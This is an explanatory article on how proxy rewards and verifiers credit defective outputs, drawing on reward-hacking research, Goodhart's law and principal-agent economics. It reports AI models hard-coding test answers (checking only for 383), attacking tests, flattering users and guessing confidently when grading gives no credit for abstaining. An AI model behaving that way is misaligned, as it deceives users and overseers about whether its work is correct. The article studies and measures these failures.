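# Proxy rewards that credit defective outputs and the incentive to release them

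## What a proxy reward is and how it comes to pay for defects

A proxy reward is a score that somebody pays for, or that a training process reinforces, in place of a quality that people want but find hard to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passed tests, which stand in for working code.

A small programming exercise shows how such a score can reward a bad output. The exercise, from a collection of basic Python problems called MBPP, asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given letter from a string. It comes with three tests, one of which expects "hello" with the letter "l" to become "heo". The letter never occurs more than twice in any of the tests. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), every solution that the best model produced passed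 all three tests but was wrong, because it deleted every occurrence of the letter. Given "hellolloll", these programs return "heoo" instead of "helollol". The 2021 researchers only counted such programs as solutions, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on MBPP problems and rewarded each program that passed the original tests. A company that trained a model this way and treated passing the tests as proof of correctness could reward the letter-deleting program and then ship it.

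### Four possible verdicts

The three tests in this example are the *verifier*, which is the test suite, program, model or person that decides whether to score an output as a success. A *defect* is a flaw that makes an output fail its real purpose or harm someone, whether or not it affects the score. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the verifier scores the output as a success and whether the output has a defect.

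| | The output is sound | The output is defective |
|---|---|---|
| **The verifier accepts it** | Correct acceptance: a program that removes only the first and last "l" | **False acceptance**: a program that deletes every "l" |
| **The verifier rejects it** | **False rejection**: the answer "0.5", when the checker compares text and its key holds "1/2" | Correct rejection: a program that removes only the first "l" and turns "hello" into "helo" |

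The literature mostly calls a false acceptance a "false positive" and a false rejection a "false negative". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, defines the rate of false acceptance as the probability that the verifier accepts an output, given that the output is wrong. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose a model writes 80 sound programs and 20 defective ones, and the tests accept all the sound ones and 5 of the defective ones. The rate of false acceptance is 5 in 20, or 25%, but only 5 of the 85 accepted programs, about 6%, are defective. If a weaker model writes 20 sound programs and 80 defective ones, the same tests with the same 25% rate accept 20 of each, so half of the accepted programs are defective.

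Software tests err mostly by accepting incorrect programs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes passing the public tests as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes has only been shown to work on the inputs tested.

Finding what a score has missed requires a *held-out test*, a check that was not used to give the reward. A held-out test is also a verifier, so it can wrongly reject correct programs too. Zhang ran about a hundred extra tests per problem. In the model Zhang studied most closely, about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed these tests were actually wrong. Many of the other failures came from faults in the extra tests, invalid inputs, differences of convention or time limits.

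### How training uses the score

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that received a high reward. A language model draws its text from possible continuations, each with some probability, so it can give different answers to the same question. Training collects several answers, scores them, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the better-scoring answers more probable.

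One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight programs pass and receive a reward of 1 while six fail and receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each pass has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the passes become more likely and the failures less likely. The calculation is the same whether or not the two passing programs are sound. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Eight letter-deleting programs that all pass would therefore make such programs neither less nor more likely.

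The reward can come from people or from an automatic check. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or choose between them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments as a single score. RL then trains the first model to raise that score, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. The score is therefore a proxy for the raters' approval, which is itself a proxy for quality.

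*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a key, or runs the code against its tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 or 0. The Tülu 3 training recipe introduced the term, and the DeepSeek-R1 model made the approach popular. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the absence of reward-model error as RLVR's key advantage, and describes a solution that passes verification without being correct as the only remaining failure. That exception is large because it covers every false acceptance, and Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

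### Three ways to earn a reward with a defect

Some defects are *undetected*, meaning the verifier does not collect the information that would reveal them. The letter-deleting program is one example. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives another, a program that should return the sorted common elements of two lists. Its last step converts the sorted result into a set, which does not preserve the order. The program passes the simple tests but fails a new one that uses [6, 8, 1] as both lists.

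Other defects are *uncounted*. The evidence is available to the verifier, but the scoring rule gives it no weight. For example, a model solving a mathematics problem often writes out its reasoning before the answer, but the checker checks only the answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a careful derivation and a correct guess with invented reasoning then receive the same reward. The guess is a success if the designer wanted only the right number, but a false acceptance if someone means to rely on the reasoning.

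In the remaining case, the defect is *score-raising*, meaning that the output scores higher because of the flaw. The standard example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Raters like agreement, so they score it higher. Wang and colleagues add that needless length and an authoritative tone can also raise a score without improving the answer. Rogero recounts a case from OpenAI, which had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. Answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures happened to score higher than comparable answers that did not. The models learned to mention them, OpenAI used their outputs to train further models, and the habit spread. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but the same mechanism would work equally well for a harmful feature.

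The same flaw can be undetected, uncounted or score-raising, depending on the reward rule. A program's slowness is undetected if nobody times the program, uncounted if a log records the timing but the bonus formula leaves it out, and score-raising if the producer charges by the hour of computing time.

The strength of the incentive also differs. An output with an undetected or uncounted defect gets the same reward as a sound one, so there is an incentive to produce the defective version only when it is easier to produce, as it often is. When a defect raises the score, the defective output gets a higher reward even if a sound one would have been no harder to produce.

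### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for the problem with rewarding a measure, comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart gave a paper, "Problems of Monetary Management", at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. In what he called a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he suggested that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". An encyclopaedia entry quoted by McIntyre (2000) explains that this happens in monetary policy because financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. A central bank that bases its policy on one measure of money gives them a reason to do so.

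Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that Goodhart's law concerns real relationships that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A score with an excellent record as a guide to quality can therefore stop being a good guide once it is rewarded, because the record dates from a time when nobody had reason to aim at the score. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, gave the law its more familiar wording in a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

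That wording hides several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus random error. Whoever picks the highest scores also picks large errors, so true quality among the winners is predictably lower than their scores suggest. No inexact measure escapes this.
- **Extremal.** Selection reaches extreme cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
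- **Causal.** The person in charge acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher changes the marks and leaves the learning alone.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody with other goals exploits the measure. The (possibly legendary) example is a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

Manheim and Garrabrant add that the size of these effects depends on how much effort goes into optimising the measure. Goodhart's own phrase was "will tend to", and a designer cannot tell from the law alone how fast a particular score will decay, or whether it will decay noticeably.

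### Reward hacking and honest error

*Reward hacking* means scoring highly without doing what the designer wanted to measure. One example is in the same 2021 study as the letter-deleting programs. A problem asks for a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. Only one of its three tests uses a number from the sequence, 383. The model wrote a program that only checks whether the input is 383.

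The letter-deleting program, by contrast, looks like a plausible attempt by someone who misread the task. But if the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, an honest error like this would earn the same as a hard-coded answer. Zhang's audit suggests that an inspector who searched only for cheating would miss a lot of wrong code. In the largest persistent stream of rewarded wrong code, all 55 wrong programs were distinct, and a scan found no signs of hacking. The models had produced the same kinds of wrong output before training began. The models were small, and the analysis was exploratory. Exploits that look deliberate were very rare in the 2021 study, but Rogero says modern AI agents often hard-code answers to tests or attack the tests themselves.

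*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) formally defines reward hacking by the result of optimisation, regardless of how it was reached. It calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over all possible policies, including those that act partly by chance, this holds only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. Useful unhackable pairs do exist for finite sets of policies, so the theorem does not rule out every practical score, only a guarantee that covers all possible behaviour.

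*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the policy it started from. If the held-out tests are taken as the true reward, Zhang's training run was not reward hacking by this definition, because the models trained on the weak tests still improved on held-out problems, even though part of their reward was for buggy code. A designer can use this definition to judge whether training did net harm, but it is too coarse to identify which defects the score rewards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining different mechanisms, such as exploiting visible tests and neglecting unmeasured quality, into a single rate of "reward hacking", and the warning applies even more strongly to honest errors.

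### When a payment becomes an incentive

A false acceptance creates an incentive only when a person or a training process responds to the score. Passing the letter-deleting programs of 2021 created no incentive, because the researchers used the tests only to evaluate the model. If the same passes had determined a programmer's bonus or the reward in RL, they would have given the programmer a reason to write more such programs or pushed the model towards producing them.

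The response can take several forms. A programmer who reads the bonus rule can plan for it before the first bonus is paid. A manager who promotes whichever product scores highest is also responding to the score, and this favors products whose scores are too high by error (the regressional effect), even if nobody has changed how they work. RL can reinforce a defect only after the model has produced it and the verifier has scored it. Reinforcing defects also does not guarantee that they become more common. Zhang found that in 12 to 14% of the answer groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so training on those groups reinforced only suspect code. Yet the share of such code among the rewarded programs did not rise over 400 training steps.

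Whether a defect does harm also depends on whether the output is released. The *producer* makes and releases the output, the *user* buys or uses it, and the *public* is everyone else it affects, including taxpayers. Suppose a software company sells the letter-deleting function to a pharmacy, which uses it to strip the slashes that enclose each entry in a prescription file. The entry "/1/2 tablet/" should become "1/2 tablet", but it becomes "12 tablet". The function passed its tests and the company made its sale, but the pharmacy has a corrupted file and a patient may get the wrong dose. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the one who made the decision an *externality*. Unless the company bears some of that cost through a contract, a lost customer or a court ruling, it gets the same reward for releasing the function as it would if the function worked.

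## Checking which defects a scoring rule pays for

An auditor can often tell from the text of a scoring rule, before anyone has worked under it, which defects it will reward. The auditor lists everything that moves the score, then everything the user or the public needs from the output that doesn't affect the score. An output can lack anything on the second list without its maker losing points. The auditor then compares the score someone would get by neglecting those items with the score they would get by putting the same effort into doing the job properly. The comparison should also include declining the task, because many rules score a refusal the same as a failure.

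Reading the rule shows the direction of the incentive but little about how strongly people or models will respond to it. If the rule is a reward in RL, the auditor should also check whether the model already produces the defect sometimes, because training can reinforce only what the model produces. Even if it does, the defect may not become more common, as the wrong code in Zhang's audit did not.

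### Paying by the unit

Suppose a worker gets $10 for every unit she finishes, whether or not it works. In eight hours she can make 8 units that all work, or she can hurry and make 12, of which 3 are defective. She earns $80 if she works carefully and $120 if she hurries.

The obvious repair is to pay only for sound units, but that isn't enough here. Nine of the 12 hasty units are sound, so haste still earns $90. To make care the better choice, the employer has to deduct an amount $d$ from the $120 for each defective unit such that

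$$120 - 3d < 80,$$

which means that $d$ must exceed $13.33. The first $10 of this is the pay for the defective unit itself. The remaining $3.33 is a fine that comes out of her pay for the good ones.

| Payment rule | 8 careful units | 12 hasty units, 3 defective | Better for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for every unit | $80 | $120 | Haste |
| $10 for every sound unit | $80 | $90 | Haste |
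| $10 for every sound unit, minus $5 for every defective one | $80 | $75 | Care |
| $80 a day | $80 | $80 | Neither |

More generally, if hurrying raises output from $n$ units to $m$, of which $k$ are defective, and the price is $p$, the deduction per defect must exceed $p(m-n)/k$. The deduction must therefore be larger when defects are rarer. If only one of the 12 hasty units were defective, the threshold would be $40. The formula assumes that the employer finds every defect. If inspection catches only half of them, the threshold doubles.

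Whether the employer should want to stop the haste depends on how much harm the defective units do. Hurrying produces 9 sound units instead of 8, so it is the better method if the defective ones can be thrown away at no cost. It is worse if the three defective units do more harm than the extra sound unit is worth. If a sound unit is worth $10, the break-even point is $3.33 of harm per defective unit, the same as the fine. An employer who knows the harm can set the fine to match it and let the worker choose her own pace. An employer who doesn't bear the harm has little reason to set the fine that high.

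### When the employer can measure only one task

The fine works only if someone can count the defects. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what an employer should do when one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not. Its examples include a production worker whose volume is easy to count but whose quality isn't, and a teacher whose pupils' test scores show basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

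In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task, $t_1$, and an unmeasured one, $t_2$. The effort costs the worker $C(t_1,t_2)$ and is worth $B(t_1,t_2)$ to the employer. The employer sees only a noisy signal of the measured effort, $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, and pays a wage of $\alpha x + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the incentive and $\beta$ is the fixed part.

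The worker adds measured effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns. Nobody pays for the unmeasured task, so the worker does it only as far as it is no burden. If the two tasks draw on the same attention, more effort on one makes the other more tiring, and raising $\alpha$ pulls effort out of the unmeasured task. When the worker still does some of both, the best incentive for the employer is

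$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how fast the marginal cost of effort rises on each task, and $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. A noisy measure (large $\sigma^2$) and a risk-averse worker (large $r$) together increase the denominator, which lowers the incentive.

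The numerator matters most for defects. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces, so the numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the denominator is 1. Suppose a unit of measured effort is worth $10 and a unit of unmeasured effort is worth $12. If a unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, the best rate is $10 − $6 = $4. If it displaces a whole unit, the best rate is $10 − $12 = −$2, and the employer should pay less for a higher score. If work on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best rate is above $10.

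Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when it is best to offer no incentive pay. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure care or attention to detail. Without any care, the job is worthless. The builder is happy to work up to some number of hours, and an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. On a fixed wage, the builder works those hours and divides them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, moving an hour from care to speed raises the builder's pay without extra effort, so the builder spends all the hours on speed and the job is worthless. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

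That sudden collapse depends on hours being perfectly interchangeable between tasks. When they are less interchangeable, the formula usually gives a weaker incentive instead of none. The result also assumes that the builder does decent work without a bonus. This is reasonable for many employees but has no direct counterpart in RL, where a model learns nothing from equal rewards. A designer can come closest to a fixed wage by training less on the score or by penalising the model more for drifting from its starting point, but both help only if the starting model was already careful.

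Another remedy in the paper is to split the job, giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weak ones. The economist Daron Acemoglu proposes something similar for AI in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026). He suspects that training one general model on many narrow metrics distorts its behaviour elsewhere, and he would prefer specialised applications, each with its own calibrated metric. He reports no test of this idea. Splitting jobs also does not address defects that arise in the measured task itself. For example, an employer can assign machine maintenance to someone else, but the worker who makes a weld also determines whether it holds.

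The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite mostly shows that real contracts match their model's predictions. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often monitor quality carefully. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. In the electronics industry, how hard it was to measure individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. Other theories could explain some of these patterns, and none of this evidence measures defects.

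Steven Kerr described the practical problem in 1975 in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples is the university that hopes for good teaching but rewards research and publication. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and can have good reasons to reward one while hoping for the other. An auditor who finds a gap between what a rule rewards and its stated aim should therefore check whether something else, such as professional pride or a second rule, already promotes that aim.

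### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The same reading works for language model tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from answering and none from declining, so it should always answer, however small $p$ is.

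Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under this grading, guessing a random date still scores better on average than declining, because the guess is right about once in 365 times. Kalai and colleagues also prove that declining is never among the best responses to this kind of grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

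Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of these is SWE-bench, which grades a model's software repair by whether it passes unit tests. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under the rubric an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

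The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost something. Suppose a right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses $k$ points. The expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)k,$$

which is positive only if $p > k/(1+k)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the designer sets $k/(1+k) = t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

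The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at $t = 0.75$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but this is a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds.) Giving 0 for a wrong answer is like withholding pay for a defective unit, in that the answer earns no reward but guessing carries no penalty.

The group calculation from the previous section shows the effect on training. Suppose a model answers the same question eight times, saying "I don't know" twice, guessing right twice and guessing wrong four times. With right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" gets the same advantage as a wrong answer, about −0.6, so training makes both less likely. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, the mean reward is −1.25. "I don't know" then has an advantage of about +0.7, a right guess about +1.3 and a wrong guess about −1.0. Training still reinforces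 right guesses, but the average advantage of guessing falls from about +0.2 to −0.2.

This arithmetic assumes the grader makes no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grade several of the benchmarks and may sometimes accept a bluff. If the grader accepts one wrong answer in five, a 3-point penalty makes answering worthwhile from about 69% confidence instead of 75%. The designer would have to raise the penalty to 4 points to restore the threshold.

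Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in each question. Otherwise, a model trained to admit uncertainty would score better on a special hallucination test but worse on nearly every other test. Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but Kalai and colleagues think this is impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the test-taker knows them. Their scheme treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as a wholly invented one.

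The penalty takes away a reason to guess, but a model also needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. If it is 90% confident but right only half the time, it will answer under a 75% threshold and lose a point per question on average. The paper also traces many errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text and no answers have been graded yet. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage.

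Later work has mostly taken up the argument about incentives. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends it to the reward models used in RLHF. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. False confidence is then a score-raising defect, as it is with other approval ratings. *PhantomBench* (2026) also cites the argument and tests models on nonexistent concepts. Any confident description of such a concept is false, so no answer key is needed. The models behaved much as they did with rare real concepts, which makes these questions a useful check on guessing. Neither paper tests the penalty rule itself, so it is still unknown how much guessing the rule would remove in practice.

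### Keeping the assembly line moving

A factory can reward output over quality without paying a piece rate, if stopping production is expensive and letting a fault through is not. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) describes how General Motors organised its assembly lines in the 1960s and 1970s. Workers repeated the same few operations every 60 seconds for eight to ten hours a day, and managers did not expect or encourage anything more. A separate quality department inspected the cars as they came off the line. A worker who noticed somebody else's mistake therefore had little reason to act on it, and the fault could remain in the car until inspection.

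Toyota made each worker responsible for spotting problems. Every station had an andon cord, which a worker pulled to summon help and pulled again, if necessary, to stop the whole line. For a popular model, a stopped line could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, and everyone in the plant would know about the loss that day. The fault prevented by the stop might have cost more, but that cost would have appeared later, as a repair bill or a customer who bought another make. A manager scored on cars built per shift would see only the cost of stopping.

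In 1986, GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, had 130 assembly defects per 100 cars, while Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan had 45. Takaoka also used less labour, at 16 hours per car against Framingham's 31, after adjustments to make the work comparable. Careful work is slower in the piece-rate example, but Takaoka's results show that an employer shouldn't assume fewer defects must mean less output.

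Two plants on different continents differ in many ways, and a count of defects does not show how many a worker had noticed and let pass. A joint venture between Toyota and GM makes the comparison more convincing. It reopened a closed GM plant in Fremont, California, where 99% of the first assembly workers had worked there for GM, and reached quality and productivity comparable to Toyota's plants in Japan. The workforce was therefore not the problem, but the cord alone doesn't fully explain the result, because Toyota's methods also included broader training and teamwork.

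Helper and Henderson argue that no formal contract could specify exactly when a worker should pull the cord. Managers had to trust the workers' judgement, and workers had to trust that managers would honour the arrangement. Judging when to pull the cord is the unmeasured task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and Toyota's approach to incentives fits their advice. Toyota collected a lot of data on its suppliers' performance and used it to find the causes of problems, but did not attach strong rewards to individual targets.

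### Counting merged code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. Every merged change counts equally, regardless of its size, its usefulness, how carefully anyone reviewed it or whether it later fails. An engineer who cared only about the number would split work into smaller changes, and a reviewer under the same pressure would approve them with less scrutiny.

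He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The more cautious estimate of the increase associated with AI use is 1.46-fold. The engineers did not reach the target by splitting their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61 and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. The timing of the increase also matched when each developer started using AI tools, with little change at the date of the announcement.

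The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The target may have encouraged the decline in human review, but so did the workload. Pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. A target that counted review as well as output would at least have made the change visible.

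It is much less certain whether more defects got through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

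Even that conclusion calls for caution. At the April 2026 level of AI use, each developer had an estimated 1.4 times as many reversals as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Reversals therefore fell by about a fifth as a share of pull requests, but users are affected by their number, which rose. Bug fixes rose even more, to 2.6 times their earlier level. He and colleagues had no records of what each fix repaired, so they could not tell whether developers were clearing up old defects or fixing new ones that AI had introduced.

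*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a larger set of data, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Humans reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. For a group labelled "fleet operators" in the study, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request. These figures suggest that reviewers are paying less attention, but they don't show how many defects reviewers missed.

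The apparent size of the gain can also depend on what is counted. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured commits, or saved sets of changes, by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by a cumulative 140% when interactive agents were added, and by 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase in coding came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. IT Brew reports an even wider spread for agents that work alongside the developer: 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. A company that paid by the line would pay for a large improvement, but its customers would see only a small part of it.

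Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate that AI is a poor substitute for the human work in the chain, so faster coding leaves people with more to do at the later stages. They also found moderately more new apps in four major marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. The new apps may have been defective or unneeded, or they may have taken users from older ones. A release count can't show which explanation is right, because a broken app raises it as much as a working one.

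## Measuring how many accepted outputs are defective

Reading a scoring rule shows which defects it will pay for. To find out how many it is paying for now, an auditor has to take outputs that the verifier has already judged and check them again by a stricter standard. The audit has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the accepted outputs and a separate sample of the rejected ones.
2. Judge each sampled output by a standard closer to its real purpose, using extra tests, a model or an expert.
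3. Run the same judge on outputs that are known to be good, to learn how often it rejects sound work. If there are outputs with known defects, run it on those too.
4. Correct the counts for the judge's errors, and give a margin of error.

Human judges should not see the original verdict before they decide. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether products recommended by language models exist in a catalogue. Its labelling form showed human judges a model judge's verdict, and the paper concedes that this pulls their labels towards the model's.

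### A worked example

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are sound and 400 defective. The verifier accepts 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the defective ones.

| | Sound | Defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 570 | 120 | 690 |
| Rejected | 30 | 280 | 310 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The verifier accepts 69% of outputs as successful, although only 60% are sound. It accepts 30% of defective outputs, which is its false-acceptance rate, and 120 of the 690 accepted outputs, or 17.4%, are defective. A user who receives only accepted outputs needs to know the defective share of those outputs, while a designer choosing between two verifiers needs the false-acceptance rate.

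A sample of accepted outputs gives only the share of them that are defective (17.4%). To work out the false-acceptance rate, the auditor also has to estimate how many defective outputs the verifier rejected, so the audit includes a sample of the rejects. In a random sample of 200 accepted outputs, about 35 would be defective, but chance alone could easily move the estimate to anywhere between 12% and 23%.

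The next table shows how quickly the defective share grows as the model gets weaker, with the same verifier throughout.

| Sound outputs in 1,000 | Reported success | Defective outputs accepted | Defective share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 88.5% | 30 | 3.4% |
| 800 | 82.0% | 60 | 7.3% |
| 600 | 69.0% | 120 | 17.4% |
| 400 | 56.0% | 180 | 32.1% |
| 200 | 43.0% | 240 | 55.8% |

An auditor who finds a 7.3% defective share on easy tasks therefore can't assume the same share on hard ones. The reported score also understates the decline. When the number of sound outputs drops from 800 to 200, true success falls by 60 points but reported success falls by only 39.

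A reported success rate can be accurate even when the verifier makes many errors. With 857 sound outputs, this verifier would wrongly accept about 43 defective outputs and wrongly reject about 43 sound ones, so its reported rate would be almost exactly right. In the catalogue study, the model judge made 24 errors, but its 8 false positives partly offset its 16 false negatives, so the net error was only 4 percentage points.

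### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the auditor knows a judge's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true share of sound outputs. Let $s$ be that share, $a$ the proportion of sound outputs that the judge accepts, $f$ its false-acceptance rate and $p$ the success rate it reports. Then

$$p = as + f(1-s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{p-f}{a-f}.$$

In the example, $s = (0.69-0.30)/(0.95-0.30) = 0.60$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula in different notation and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for deciding which kinds of output to label for calibration.

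The correction depends on accurate estimates of $a$ and $f$. Suppose the auditor estimates $f$ from just ten outputs with known defects. On average the verifier accepts three of them, but there is about a 30% chance that it accepts at most one or at least five. One acceptance would give a corrected success rate of 69%, and five would give 42%. The catalogue study had only three labelled examples of products outside one of its catalogues, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the judge barely separates good outputs from bad, because $a-f$ is then close to zero. It also notes that reusing the error rates for a second model assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' outputs.

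The stricter judge in the audit needs the same correction. If it caught every defect among the accepted outputs but also rejected 10% of the sound ones, it would flag 25.7% of the accepted outputs, although only 17.4% are defective. The auditor could measure the 10% by running the judge on outputs known to be sound, then recover the true defect rate as $(0.257-0.10)/0.90 = 0.174$.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

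A March 2026 study did this kind of audit on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench with 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, a model writes a patch, or set of code changes, without seeing the tests that will grade it. The researchers asked four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches as they normally would. Two maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

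To calibrate the maintainers' reviews, the researchers mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which raised 34% to 50%. This is the correction formula with $a = 0.68$ and $f = 0$. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch and that they reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

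After this adjustment, the automatic grader's success rate averaged about 24 percentage points above the maintainers' rate, compared with about 35 points before it. These gaps imply that roughly 58% of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged 23% of all the patches, or 33% after the adjustment. The researchers say that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

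The calibration sample had only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for merged human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. The study did not account for this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too large.

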